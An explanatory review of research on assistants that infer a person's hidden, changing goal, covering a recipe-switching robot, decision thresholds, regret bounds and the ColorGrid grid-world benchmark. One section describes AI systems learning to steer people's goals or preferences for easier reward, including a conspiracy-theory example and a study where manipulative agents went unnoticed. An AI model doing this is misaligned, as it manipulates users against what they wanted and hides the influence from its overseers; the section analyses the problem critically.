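People can learn roughly how often to expect a change. In an experiment by Glaze and colleagues, participants judged which of two triangles each star in a sequence had come from. Between blocks of trials, the experimenters changed the probability that the source would switch from one star to the next, using values between 0.05 and 0.95, without telling the participants. The switch rates that best explained participants' choices correlated with the true rates at 0.72, so people adapted, though imperfectly. A trained assistant may expect goals to change as often as they did in training. Testing it at a different rate shows whether it can revise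 that expectation.

### How often the goal should switch

The switch rate also determines what a test can measure. If the goal changes with probability 1/1000 per step, about 90 percent of 100-step episodes have no change. An assistant that infers the goal once and never reconsiders will then score almost as well as one that handles switches properly.

If the goal changes too often, the evidence goes out of date before the assistant can use it. In the extreme case, past evidence is useless because every option is equally likely at each step, whatever the previous one was. This happens at a switch rate of 2/3 with three colours and 1/2 with two alternatives.

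A test becomes uninformative well before that point, because the assistant needs time both to notice the new goal and to help with it. Suppose the assistant takes four steps to recognise the change and five to reach a useful block. With a switch rate of 1/6 per step, fewer than one goal in five lasts more than nine steps, compared with more than four in five at a rate of 1/48. The default rate in *ColorGrid* is 2 percent per step, which is close to the slower rate and makes goals last 50 steps on average. No one rate suits every environment. Goals need to last longer when the map is large, when tasks are slow, or when people heading for different goals start out along the same path.

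### Thirty recipes and one change of mind

Ghose and colleagues tested their method for recognising switches mainly in simulation, with 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. They ran all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, with one recipe as the first goal and the other as the second, and averaged the results over three trials. The human and the robot took turns, starting with the human, and a dish took 28.7 steps on average when neither made a mistake.

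One of the three simulated humans kept the same goal throughout. The second could switch goals at a random point but always took a correct step for its current recipe. The third could also switch, and made a mistake with probability 0.1 at each step. The program that controlled them had a plan for each recipe, which specified which steps had to come in order and which could come at any time. Ghose and colleagues limited each human to one switch to keep the trials comparable, but their method doesn't require this.

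#### Tracking the actions that still count

The robot has a list of all 30 recipes and a bank of many, but not all, of the ways to make each one. It keeps several *candidate sequences*, each a selection of the human's past actions that might all belong to the current recipe. Whenever the human acts, the robot adds that action to every candidate. It infers that the human has switched recipes only if none of the candidates then fits a recipe.

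The robot then has to decide which earlier actions are still relevant. Suppose the cook has fetched berries, switched on the blender and put yogurt in a glass, and no recipe includes all three actions. Trying every selection would take too long after many actions, because the number of selections doubles with each action. Instead, the robot ranks past actions by *generality*, or how common they are across the recipes in its bank, and drops the least general first. If few recipes use the blender, it drops that action and finds that berries and yogurt in a glass fit a parfait. It keeps up to three such selections, since more than one explanation may be possible.

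This rule detects a change only when an action rules out the old recipe. If the cook switches from a smoothie to a parfait but keeps fetching ingredients that both require, the robot cannot detect the switch. The rule can also register a mistake as a switch. At a 10 percent mistake rate, a human who takes about 14 of the 28.7 steps makes between one and two mistakes per dish, so mistakes are at least as common as changes of goal. Because the robot always keeps the newest action when it searches for a new explanation, a mistake can make it temporarily drop good evidence, which makes the condition with mistakes the most demanding of the three.

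The robot chooses its action by looking up to three moves ahead from each candidate sequence. It prefers actions that are useful for many of the recipes that still look possible, so its work is likely to help whatever the dish turns out to be. Neither the robot nor the human can repeat an action, so this preference also leaves the human with the more distinctive steps. Ghose and colleagues call these *differentiating actions* because they reveal which recipe the human is following.

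Computing exact probabilities for all the recipes would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate them from the set of actions taken so far. It learned from examples drawn from 300,000 sampled sequences and identified the right recipe for 86.8 percent of those held back for testing. Even with the classifier, the robot needed two to five seconds per action on a powerful graphics card.

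#### Measures and results

Ghose and colleagues score the robot's guesses by the number of steps to the first correct guess after a switch, the share of steps at which the guess was right, and how much of the interaction had passed at the last wrong guess. They use the last wrong guess partly because, as they acknowledge, the first correct one may be luck. The fourth measure, the number of extra steps the pair took to finish, comes closest to measuring help. They call it the "number of mistakes", but it counts steps the robot wasted as well as the human's errors. If the robot does nothing useful, the human has to carry out the whole recipe alone on every other turn, so the dish takes about twice as long.

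The main comparison was with a recursive Bayesian filter, which Jain and Argall developed in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (2018) to infer the goal of a person steering an assistive robot. The filter uses the predict and update stages described above, and Ghose and colleagues adapted it to cooking. Two other methods tried to make the human reveal the goal but assumed it was fixed. They served mainly to show how much an assistant loses by ignoring goal changes.

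When the goal stayed the same, the new method and the filter both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the interaction, earlier than the other two methods. When the goal could switch, the new method settled on the right recipe sooner than the other three and guessed correctly more often. It also added few extra steps with all three humans.

It is harder to say which part of the method produced the improvement, because the filter differs from it in two ways. The filter reduces the past to one probability per recipe, so it can't reinterpret an earlier action, a weakness that candidate sequences should fix. It also chose the robot's actions differently. It picked the action that served the most similar recipes to the human's last action, while the new method tried to prompt actions that would distinguish between recipes. Testing the filter with the new method's way of choosing actions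 would have separated the two effects.

The smoothie demonstration, with a physical robot and a researcher as the cook, adds little on this point. It covered only one pair of recipes, and the scoring was lenient, because the robot only had to place the right recipe among its top three predictions. Both methods were tested on the same scripted switch, which made the comparison fair but doesn't show how the robot would do with someone who hesitates, backtracks or has never seen the system.

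One limit that Ghose and colleagues acknowledge is that the robot needs a complete list of goals, so it can't recognise a dish that isn't on the list. Fu and colleagues avoid this by having a language model propose goals, and their robot returns full control to the user when none of the proposals fits. In their 12-person study, participants spent less time steering the robot arm than with earlier methods. But the user and robot jointly controlled one arm, so the study doesn't show that the approach would work for two cooks.

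Strict turn-taking is another limit, because neither side can wait. A person in a real kitchen might pause, and an unsure robot might do best to watch for a moment. The ban on repeated actions affects the results even more. It is part of the reason the robot can push the human towards distinctive steps by doing the common ones first. This would be much less effective in a task where people repeatedly collect the same kind of block.

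### When the assistant changes the goal

The simulated cooks changed recipes at random, so the robot's actions could not cause a switch. A real cook who finds yogurt and a glass on the counter might decide to make a parfait because they are there. The probability of the next goal then also depends on the state of the kitchen and the assistant's action, and $P(\theta' \mid \theta)$ becomes $P(\theta' \mid \theta, s, a^R)$. An assistant trained for reward may learn to change the cook's goal because that is easier than helping the cook achieve it.

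Parekh and Losey show how this can happen without anyone intending it. In their tower-building task, the robot gets a higher reward for blocks that it can reach easily, and it learns actions that lead the person to reach for those blocks too. They present this as better coordination. That may be right if the person doesn't mind which blocks they use, but if the person had wanted a particular block, the robot would be failing to help.

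An assistant can score well on reward and accuracy by steering the person toward a new goal instead of inferring what they wanted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person wants red blocks, which are far away, so the pair collects one every six steps. Over 48 steps, helping earns 8 points. Blue blocks are closer, and the pair can collect one every two steps. If the assistant spends the first six steps getting the person interested in blue, the pair earns 21 points in the remaining 42 steps, but none by the person's original goal. The assistant's guesses about the goal may also improve, since it helped to choose the goal.

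*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem by extending the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change and the AI system's actions can affect it. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them at first and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories is the best policy whenever there are more than two steps, since the total reaches +100 after three.

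Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would solve the problem here but create another. People also change their minds for good reasons, and a system that serves only the first goal will hold them to it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should count:

| What the score uses | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The preferences held at each step | rewards changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy |
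| The preferences held at the end | gives even more freedom to influence the person, since earlier views don't count |
| The preferences held at the start | can hold people to goals they have outgrown |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The preferences at each step, with any influence on them forbidden | may allow little except inaction |
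| The preferences at each step, looking only one step ahead | still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | someone has to choose it |
| All the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | in many cases only inaction qualifies |

None of the eight works in every case, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a simple solution exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values. If so, choosing between someone's earlier and later preferences wouldn't settle what it means to help them.

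*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation (2025)* found this kind of influence in an experiment. Participants rated the options in financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI agent. Among those who talked to a manipulative agent, ratings of the best options fell and ratings of harmful ones rose. Yet they judged the manipulative agents much as other participants judged the non-manipulative ones, so a satisfaction survey at the end of a test would probably not have revealed the problem.

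Benchmarks can avoid much of this difficulty by changing the goal at random, independently of the assistant. The score at each step can then safely use the current goal, because the assistant can't make an easier goal more likely. *ColorGrid* does this with random colour changes. Tests with real people lack this advantage, as do tests in which a simulated human picks its next goal based on what is nearby.

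In those tests, experimenters could check whether the assistant changes people's goals by running the same task with an inactive assistant and comparing which goals people take up and how often they abandon the difficult ones. This check follows from Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence, which is that a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* uses a similar comparison to propose limits on the total shift in a person's preferences and on the shift in any single step. It allows baselines other than inaction, such as a human tutor in education. A difference between people with the active assistant and people with the inactive one would show that the assistant had affected their goals, but not whether the effect was bad. For example, someone may give up on red blocks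 because the assistant has shown them that none are left.

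## When an assistant should act on a guess, and how well it could do

An assistant that waits until it is certain of a changing goal may never help, because the goal can change again before it has enough evidence. It has to act on a guess at some point, and how confident it should be before acting depends on how much the right help would benefit the person and how much harm the wrong help would do.

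### The break-even belief

Suppose right help earns $r$ points, wrong help costs $c$ points, and doing nothing earns zero. If the assistant's belief that its help is right is $b$, it can expect to gain

$$b\,r - (1-b)\,c,$$

which is positive when

$$b > \frac{c}{r+c}.$$

In the grid with red, blue and green blocks, an assistant with no evidence gives each colour a probability of 1/3. Three payoffs then lead to three different decisions:

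| Right block / wrong block | Break-even belief | Average points per block with no evidence | Best choice with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | 1/2 | −1/3 | take nothing |
| +2 / −1 | 1/3 | 0 | makes no difference |
| +4 / −1 | 1/5 | +2/3 | take everything |

Suppose the assistant has once seen for certain that the goal is red, and the switch rate is again 1/48. Its belief that the goal is still red then decays towards 1/3 as before. With payoffs of +1 and −1, red blocks remain worth taking until that belief falls below 1/2. The belief is 0.504 after 43 steps and 0.498 after 44, so the assistant can act on a single sighting for 43 steps.

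With payoffs of +2 and −1, red is always worth taking because its probability stays slightly above the break-even probability of 1/3, though the expected gain shrinks to almost nothing. Blue and green stay below 1/3 and are never worth taking. With payoffs of +4 and −1, the assistant should also start by taking only red. Blue and green each pass the break-even probability of 1/5 after 29 steps, and from then on the assistant should take any block it can easily reach.

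While the evidence is fresh, then, the best assistant treats the colours differently under all three payoffs. If it comes across one block of each colour and knows the goal, its options are worth the following:

| Right block / wrong block | Takes all three | Takes none | Takes only the goal colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| +2 / −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| +4 / −1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

For an assistant that ignores the human, the best policy is to take every block under some payoffs and none under others. This affects how to interpret results from *ColorGrid*, which has an adjustable reward structure and a hidden, switching goal that IPPO failed to handle. Under a generous payoff, a follower can earn a respectable score by collecting every block, without having learned anything from the leader.

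### Waiting, travelling and acting to learn

The break-even rule compares acting now with never acting. The assistant can usually also wait a moment, which may be better than acting now even when its belief is well above the threshold.

In the earlier example, after the human took one step towards a blue block, the assistant's belief was 0.486 in blue and 0.375 in red. Suppose the assistant will take just one block, either now or one step later, and scores +4 for the right block and −1 for a wrong one. Taking blue now is worth 1.43 points on average. If the assistant waits, there is a 44 percent chance that the human takes another step towards blue, which raises the belief in blue to 0.764 and the value of a blue block to 2.82 points. Otherwise red becomes the better guess, with a belief of 0.535, and is worth 1.67 points. Waiting is therefore worth 2.18 points on average, 0.75 more than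 acting now, even though the belief in blue is already far above the break-even value of 1/5. Waiting is the right choice unless the assistant could have earned more than 0.75 points in the lost step. With scores of +1 and −1, acting now loses 0.03 points on average, while waiting a step and then acting earns 0.27.

Travel time also matters, because the goal that counts is the one the human has when the assistant takes the block, not when it sets off. If the nearest red block is five steps away, the assistant with one old sighting of red has to leave by step 38 to arrive while its belief is still above 1/2. A closer block can also be the better choice even if its colour is less likely to be the goal. With the beliefs above and payoffs of +4 and −1, a blue block six steps away is worth about 0.24 points per step of walking, while a red one two steps away is worth 0.44. The assistant usually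 doesn't have to choose a block before it starts walking. It can head for a spot between the two, keep watching the human, and decide when it gets there.

The break-even rule also leaves out what the assistant could learn by acting. Take the +1/−1 payoff again, with no evidence, but let the assistant see its reward after each block. An assistant that applied the rule one block at a time would never act. If it takes a red block anyway, it has a 1/3 chance of gaining a point and finding the goal. Otherwise it loses a point and is left with two equally likely colours. Trying one of those has an average payoff of zero and reveals the goal. The whole experiment loses 1/3 of a point on average, but every further block of the right colour then earns a point until the goal changes.

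Hiding the reward during the episode removes this option, but the assistant can still act to learn in other ways, such as asking a question or moving to where it can see the human. Fern and colleagues argued that planning such actions is often unnecessary, because people's first few actions tend to reveal their goals even if the assistant does nothing. Their assistants therefore estimated the goal and chose the action that looked best at that moment, which could be doing nothing. Searching further ahead improved performance only slightly and took significantly more computation. This approach is reasonable when goals are fixed and soon obvious, but less safe when they change, because the assistant then needs new evidence repeatedly.

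Acting to learn matters more when people don't yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) modelled such a person as someone choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. The human saw the rewards, but the robot saw only the human's choices. In one version, the robot decided at each turn whether to choose an option itself or let the human choose. The trained robot first tried options so that the human could learn about them, then watched what the human picked, and finally chose the option that seemed best. It skipped the initial trials if it modelled the human as already knowing the payoffs and making only occasional mistakes.

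That mistaken model can do lasting harm. Suppose the robot always chooses the option the human has chosen most often, while the human always chooses the one with the best results so far. An unlucky early result can lead the human to abandon the better option, and the robot then never gives them a reason to try it again. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases such a pair has a nonzero chance of settling permanently on the worse option.

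### The best possible help with a fixed goal

An ideal assistant would weigh all these considerations at once, but its policy can be extremely hard to work out. Fern and Tadepalli studied the hidden-goal Markov decision process, a model in which the human's policy is known but the goal is not. They proved that deciding whether any assistant could reach a given average score in this model is *PSPACE-complete*, even if every action has a predictable effect on the world. This places the problem among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists don't expect any fast method to work on all large cases.

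The proof turns assistance into a logic game. The human secretly picks one clause, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_4$", from a logical formula. The two players take turns setting the variables to true or false, and the human sets theirs by tossing a coin. The assistant earns a point if the secret clause is true, so it can be sure of the point only if its choices make every clause true however the coins land. Deciding whether it can do so is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

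Fern and Tadepalli themselves call such cases pathological. The assistant can learn nothing about the clause from the human's coin tosses until the game is over, whereas it can usually learn something about real people's goals from their actions. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every assistance problem, but it doesn't show that problems set in kitchens or grids of coloured blocks are hard.

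They then studied a more restricted model, the *helper action MDP*. Before each human action, the assistant offers help with one particular action, for example by opening one of several doors. If that action suits the human's goal, the human takes it and the pair earns one point. If not, the human ignores the offer and takes another action that suits the goal, and the pair loses no points. In the break-even rule, $c$ is therefore zero and so is the threshold, which means the assistant never has a reason to withhold help and only has to choose which action to offer.

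Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the world itself can behave randomly, but a simple policy comes close. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the human has done, weighted by how likely each goal was at the start. It then offers the action that suits the largest share of that list. Fern and Tadepalli proved that, on average, the human rejects no more offers per episode than the *entropy* of the initial goal distribution,

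$$H = \sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(g)},$$

where $p(g)$ is the initial probability of goal $g$. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed on average to identify the goal under an ideal questioning scheme. An assistant that knew the goal would have no rejections, so the number of rejections is the assistant's *regret*, the reward it loses by not knowing.

This is because each rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the rejected action suited at least half of the list, by weight, the rejection rules out all of those goals. If it suited less than half, so did the action the human took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable one. Only goals that suit the human's action stay on the list. After $n$ rejections, the goals still on the list had a combined initial probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal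 is always among them, so $n$ can't exceed $\log_2(1/p(g))$. Averaging this limit over goals gives the entropy.

With eight equally likely recipes, the human rejects at most three offers, however long the cooking takes. If one recipe has a probability of 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each, the human rejects at most 1.9 offers on average. No policy can do much better in general. Fern and Tadepalli describe a task in which the human passes through a series of forks to reach one of the goals, and is equally likely to go either way at each fork. With eight goals there are three forks, so any assistant guesses wrong 1.5 times on average.

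The assistant doesn't need to know the initial probabilities. If it treats all goals as equally likely, the human rejects at most $\log_2 N$ offers, where $N$ is the number of goals. If each goal has only one suitable action in each situation, the simple policy is the best possible. When several actions suit a goal, which one the assistant offers first can matter more. In the doorman task, one policy leads to at most one rejection from the starting square, but first offering to open the door on the right can lead to two.

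### Why a changing goal breaks the bound

The proof relies on the true goal staying on the list. If the human switches to a goal that the assistant has already crossed off, their actions may not suit any goal still on the list. A careless human causes the same problem without changing goals, because a single action that doesn't suit the true goal permanently removes it from the list.

The theorem also covers changing goals if a "goal" means a whole schedule, such as red for 30 steps and then blue for 50. A schedule is fixed even when the colour changes, so the proof still works, but there are many more schedules than colours. With three colours and a switch rate of 1/48, the entropy starts at 1.6 bits and grows by about 0.17 bits per step. Over 100 steps, the bound rises from at most 1.6 rejections to about 18, though the colour changes only about twice on average. The bound still holds,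 but we can no longer learn much from it about how well an assistant could do.

The other assumption that fails in the coloured grid is that mistakes carry no penalty. An assistant that takes a wrong block loses a point, and the human can't ignore the mistake. The simple policy makes an offer at every step because waiting gains nothing in its model, so it would behave badly with payoffs of +1 and −1.

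### Learning to help when the goal can change every round

In a 2026 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the goal change as often as every round. In round $t$, the human sees the current goal $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The goals can follow any sequence that is fixed before play begins.

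Their measure, *assistance regret*, compares what the pair earned over $T$ rounds with what the best unchanging pair of policies would have earned on the same goals:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $\pi_H$ assigns a human action to each goal, $\pi_A$ assigns an assistant action to each human action, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best total that the pair is trying to match.

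This standard is lower than the score of an assistant that knows the goal. Suppose there are three equally frequent goals, the human has only two possible actions, and the pair earns a point whenever the assistant picks the right goal. An assistant that knows the goal would earn a point every round. Under the best pair of policies, the human signals two of the goals with different actions and the assistant gets the third wrong, so the pair earns a point in two rounds out of three. An assistant could therefore have almost no assistance regret and still be wrong a third of the time.

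Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning methods for both players that take a manageable amount of computation and achieve low regret for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. If the best fixed pair of policies would have scored 1,000 points, the learners can expect at least 632, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The human uses the goals so far to compute a good pair of policies, follows the human's half of the pair, and rarely changes it. For each human action, the assistant keeps a separate record of which responses have worked well, and it can adapt when the human's policy changes.

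Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average loss per round falls as $T^{-1/4}$. Cutting that average to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that links strings of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and the same improvement takes about 100 times as many rounds. No method can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate by more than logarithmic factors. But agreeing on a code beforehand demands a lot of a person who only wants help, and the $T^{3/4}$ rate also assumes that the human follows a particular learning method.

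The fraction 0.63 can't be improved in general either, unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised programs could quickly solve a large class of problems that researchers believe are intractable. The proof uses a covering problem in which each possible response from the assistant satisfies some set of goals, and the human has $k$ signals whose only use is to tell the assistant what to do. The pair must choose $k$ responses, one per signal, that together satisfy as many goals as possible. Even when some choice would satisfy every goal, finding one that is sure to satisfy much more than 63 percent of them is intractable in large cases.

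This barrier is not a problem for small benchmarks. If there are three goals and each player has three actions, a computer can try all 729 pairs of policies, but it can't try all $10^{40}$ pairs if there are 30 recipes and each player has ten actions.

The condition that the goals are fixed in advance is essential. If an opponent could choose each new goal after studying the players' behaviour, it could always pick one that they are likely to get wrong. With three goals and two human actions, the opponent can hold the players to at most half a point per round on average, while the best fixed pair would earn at least two thirds, so the players fall behind by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they learn. A person who changes their mind is not this kind of opponent. A benchmark meets the condition if it switches goals at random, regardless of what the assistant does, but may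 not if it picks new goals in response to play.

Two features make the theory a poor model of goal inference as *ColorGrid* tests it. First, the assistant sees the reward after every round, so it can learn which response to a given action earns reward without inferring what the human wants. Second, the assistant in the best fixed pair responds only to the human's latest action. When goals last for dozens of steps, an assistant that remembers earlier actions could do better. In the example with three goals and two actions, the human could signal the goal over two rounds, and the assistant would then be right until the goal changed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions under one goal for future work.

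### Humans who act to be understood

The best assistant described so far relies on whatever evidence the human happens to provide. A human who wants to be understood can often provide better evidence, sometimes with no extra effort. For instance, the airline passenger could turn towards the right gate at once instead of walking straight ahead first, without making the route any longer.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analysed this with a block-building game. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the person. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, so the robot should build whichever shape it estimates is more likely.

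A *literal* robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants A has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants B could equally well start at the side or on top. A side block is therefore twice as likely under A as under B. If the robot's belief in A was $b$ before the move, it is now

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For any $b$ below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, and the robot finishes shape B. Starting on top wouldn't help, since that fits only shape B, so a person who wants A can't get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit the *inference ceiling*, because even a perfectly rational human can't raise the robot's belief above it.

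A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person takes its reactions into account. Suppose that $b$ is 0.2 and that the person expects a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. For someone who wants B, a top block is clearer than a side block because it rules out A and makes the robot less likely to go wrong. With moderate noise in the robot's choices, a top block earns this person 1.76 points on average, compared with 1.32 for a side block. Someone who wants A still does best with a side block. The pragmatic robot can therefore infer A from a side block and B from a top block, and in the limit of a perfectly rational human, it becomes certain after one move.

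In this game, the person loses nothing by being clear, since shape B is just as easy to build from either end. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever each goal has its own distinct signals and the person can use them without lowering the score, one round of this reasoning lets the pair score as well as if the robot had known the goal all along. In the paperclip example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, the human had to give up 0.02 points to teach the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what happens when one action is the best signal for several goals, and they tested the method only in the simulated block game.

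Pragmatic reading is a bet that the person really is trying to be clear. Suppose the person wants A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent, and compare the average scores of the two robots:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person tries to be clear |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80 percent of the time whatever the person does. The pragmatic robot is always right about people who communicate clearly. Among people who aren't thinking about the robot, it misreads half of those who want B, because they happen to start at the side. In this example, it is right more often than the literal robot only if more than half of people try to be clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts of this kind, but argue that a pragmatic robot at least leaves people able to get what they want. This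 helps people who want A, since the literal robot never builds it, but only if they know or can work out how the robot will read them.

People can also reveal useful information without meaning to. One strategy that Chan and colleagues studied was to stick with an option after a success and switch after a failure. This works poorly for someone alone, because they abandon the best option whenever it fails. But a robot can tell from each choice whether the last one paid off, and with a suitable robot the pair can do as well as the best possible learner. Chan and colleagues conclude that people who do better alone aren't necessarily easier to help.

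Clear signals could be especially useful after a goal switch. The block-game result holds for any starting belief that leaves both shapes possible, so in principle a person could use a single move to correct an assistant that was almost sure of the old goal. However, the proof assumes that the goal stays fixed, and the person would have to realise that the assistant was still working towards the old goal.

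## ColorGrid, a grid world with a hidden, switching goal

The leader in *ColorGrid* is a program that collects blocks of whichever colour is currently the goal, without trying to signal that goal to the follower. The follower, which is the assistant, isn't given a model of how leaders behave, so it can't start by applying Bayes' rule to the leader's actions. It has to learn by trial and error that watching the leader is useful.

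### The grid and its rules

The default grid has 32 by 32 cells. About 102 blocks, 34 in each of three colours, fill 10 percent of them. At every time step, each agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. An agent collects a block by entering its cell, and both agents receive a reward of +1 if the block has the goal colour and −1 if it doesn't. A new block of the same colour then appears in a random empty cell. The agents can't pass through each other, so one could block the other's way, but the designers didn't see this happen when they watched the agents play.

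The designers want the follower to act as a second collector, going for the nearest goal block that the leader isn't already after. This could roughly double what the pair earns. From a cell well away from the edges, the nearest block of a given colour is about three and a half steps away on average, and the nearest block of any colour is about two.

The follower sees the board as five layers of zeros and ones, three for the blocks (one per colour) and two for the agents' positions. Three more numbers mark the goal colour for an agent allowed to know it, but an uninformed follower gets three zeros. The follower doesn't see the reward, so it can't find the goal colour by trial and error within an episode.

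Users can change the size of the grid, the density of blocks, the rewards, the switch rate, the number of agents, and whether the follower knows the goal. The last setting is especially useful because it lets experimenters run the same world with and without the follower having to infer the goal.

### How long a goal lasts

The default chance of a switch at each step is

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{32} = \frac{1}{48} \approx 2.08\%.$$

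The designers chose 1/32 to give the leader time to reach a block of the new colour before the next switch. They attribute the factor of 2/3 to the one-in-three chance that a random draw repeats the current colour. But they also write that the goal switches after 32 steps on average, whereas a rate of 1/48 would mean 48 steps.

The most likely explanation is that 32 steps is the average time between draws. One draw in three picks the same colour again, so a goal would last 48 steps on average. But if the program makes a draw with probability 1/48 at each step and can still pick the same colour, goals last 72 steps on average. The designers score the agents over 128 steps, in which the goal would change 2.7 times if goals last 48 steps and 1.8 times if they last 72. The difference hardly affects the main results, but anyone who rebuilds the environment would need to know which figure is right.

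### The learner

The designers trained the agents with IPPO, usually for 80 million steps. Each agent has its own neural network, which scans the board for local patterns and compresses the result into 192 numbers. One branch turns these numbers into a choice among the four moves, and another estimates future reward. An uninformed follower also has an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next.

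The follower needs this memory even to tell which colour the leader has just taken. When the leader enters a cell, the block there disappears, so the current board doesn't show its colour. The follower must have noted which blocks were next to the leader, kept that information through the compression to 192 numbers, and matched it to the leader's new position. It must then remember the colour until it reaches a block of its own. A programmer could write this in a few lines, but a network has to learn it through reward, and no step increases the reward until the others are in place.

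To make learning easier, the designers tried several additions. One is the extra task of predicting the goal colour, which changes the quantity that training minimises to

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} - \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i \log \hat{c}_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for the goal colour and 0 for the others, $\hat{c}_i$ is the probability the network gives to colour $i$, and $\kappa$ is the weight of the task, normally 0.2. At that weight, a network that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives the right colour 0.9 has a loss of 0.02.

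The designers also added a penalty for incorrect blocks that starts at zero, begins to rise after 4 million steps and reaches its full size after 10 million. They tried a penalty for agents that come within about ten steps of each other, and a small reward for being near goal blocks, with a matching penalty for being near incorrect blocks.

### Three payoffs and three followers

The clearest test of goal inference used a leader that the designers had trained beforehand and then froze, so that its policy no longer changed. They trained a new, uninformed follower beside it under each of three payoffs, without the prediction task or the gradual penalty:

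| Right block / wrong block | Average value of a random block | What the follower learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| +4 / −1 | +2/3 | take every block |
| +2 / −1 | 0 | take the goal colour often and the others less often |
| +1 / −1 | −1/3 | take nothing |

The first and last followers ended up with the best policy for an assistant that ignores the human. Under the generous payoff, a follower can easily get stuck on that policy. At about two steps per block, a follower that takes everything earns roughly a third of a point per step. A follower that went only for the goal colour, and was right nine times out of ten, would earn about one point per step. But to improve that much, a follower that takes everything has to start skipping blocks that earn points on average, which helps only if it skips the right ones.

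Under the harsh payoff, the follower probably fails because it first learns from the penalty to avoid all blocks, which then leaves it with little reward. The designers blame the lack of reward itself. They think the follower rarely happens to take a goal block just after the leader takes one, so it seldom experiences the connection. That is doubtful for the start of training. The network has no action for standing still, so an untrained follower wanders about and often walks into blocks. PPO learns here from batches of 2,048 steps, and in each early batch the follower should take dozens of goal blocks, most of them soon after the leader took one. But it should also take about twice as many incorrect blocks, and the easiest thing to learn from the batch is that taking a block loses a third of a point on average. Once the follower steers around all blocks, it rarely takes a goal block after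 the leader does. Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar account of why an assistant trained with PPO built almost nothing in their Minecraft game.

With rewards of +2 and −1, taking blocks at random earns nothing on average, so the follower has no incentive to take all of them or none. This probably lets it keep sampling blocks until it learns that the colours differ. The designers infer that this follower had sometimes learned to use the leader's behaviour. It is hard to see how else it could have preferred the right colour, since the colour changed at random and the follower saw neither the goal nor the reward. But it may still not have helped, because a follower that stays beside the leader and takes the blocks the leader was about to take will collect mostly the right colour and add little to the total.

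### The rule that beat them all

*ColorGrid* reports that a simple program did significantly better than all three trained followers. Until the leader collects a block, the program only steps into empty neighbouring cells. It then heads for the nearest block of the same colour, using A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. It switches to another colour only when the leader collects a block of that colour.

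This rule should do well at the default switch rate. If the leader needs four or five steps to reach a block of the new colour, the copying follower would be wrong about the colour for only about a tenth of a 48-step goal. With payoffs of +1 and −1, it would earn about 0.8 points per block, compared with 1 for a follower that always knew the goal. A cleverer follower, such as one that noticed from the leader's change of direction that the goal had switched, could therefore gain little at the default settings. More switches or fewer blocks would widen the gap, up to a point.

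One weak point in the comparison is that the paper describes the copying program in two ways. In the main text, the program is given "the true reward color" whenever the leader collects a block, but in the caption of the results plot, it follows the last colour the leader took. The two versions behave the same only if the leader never takes a wrong block. It might take one, because its path search looks for the shortest route and nothing in the description makes it go around blocks of other colours. A leader that ignored those blocks would hit one on perhaps one trip in six. The main-text version would then learn the true goal while the caption version would be misled, so only the caption version is a fair baseline for goal inference.

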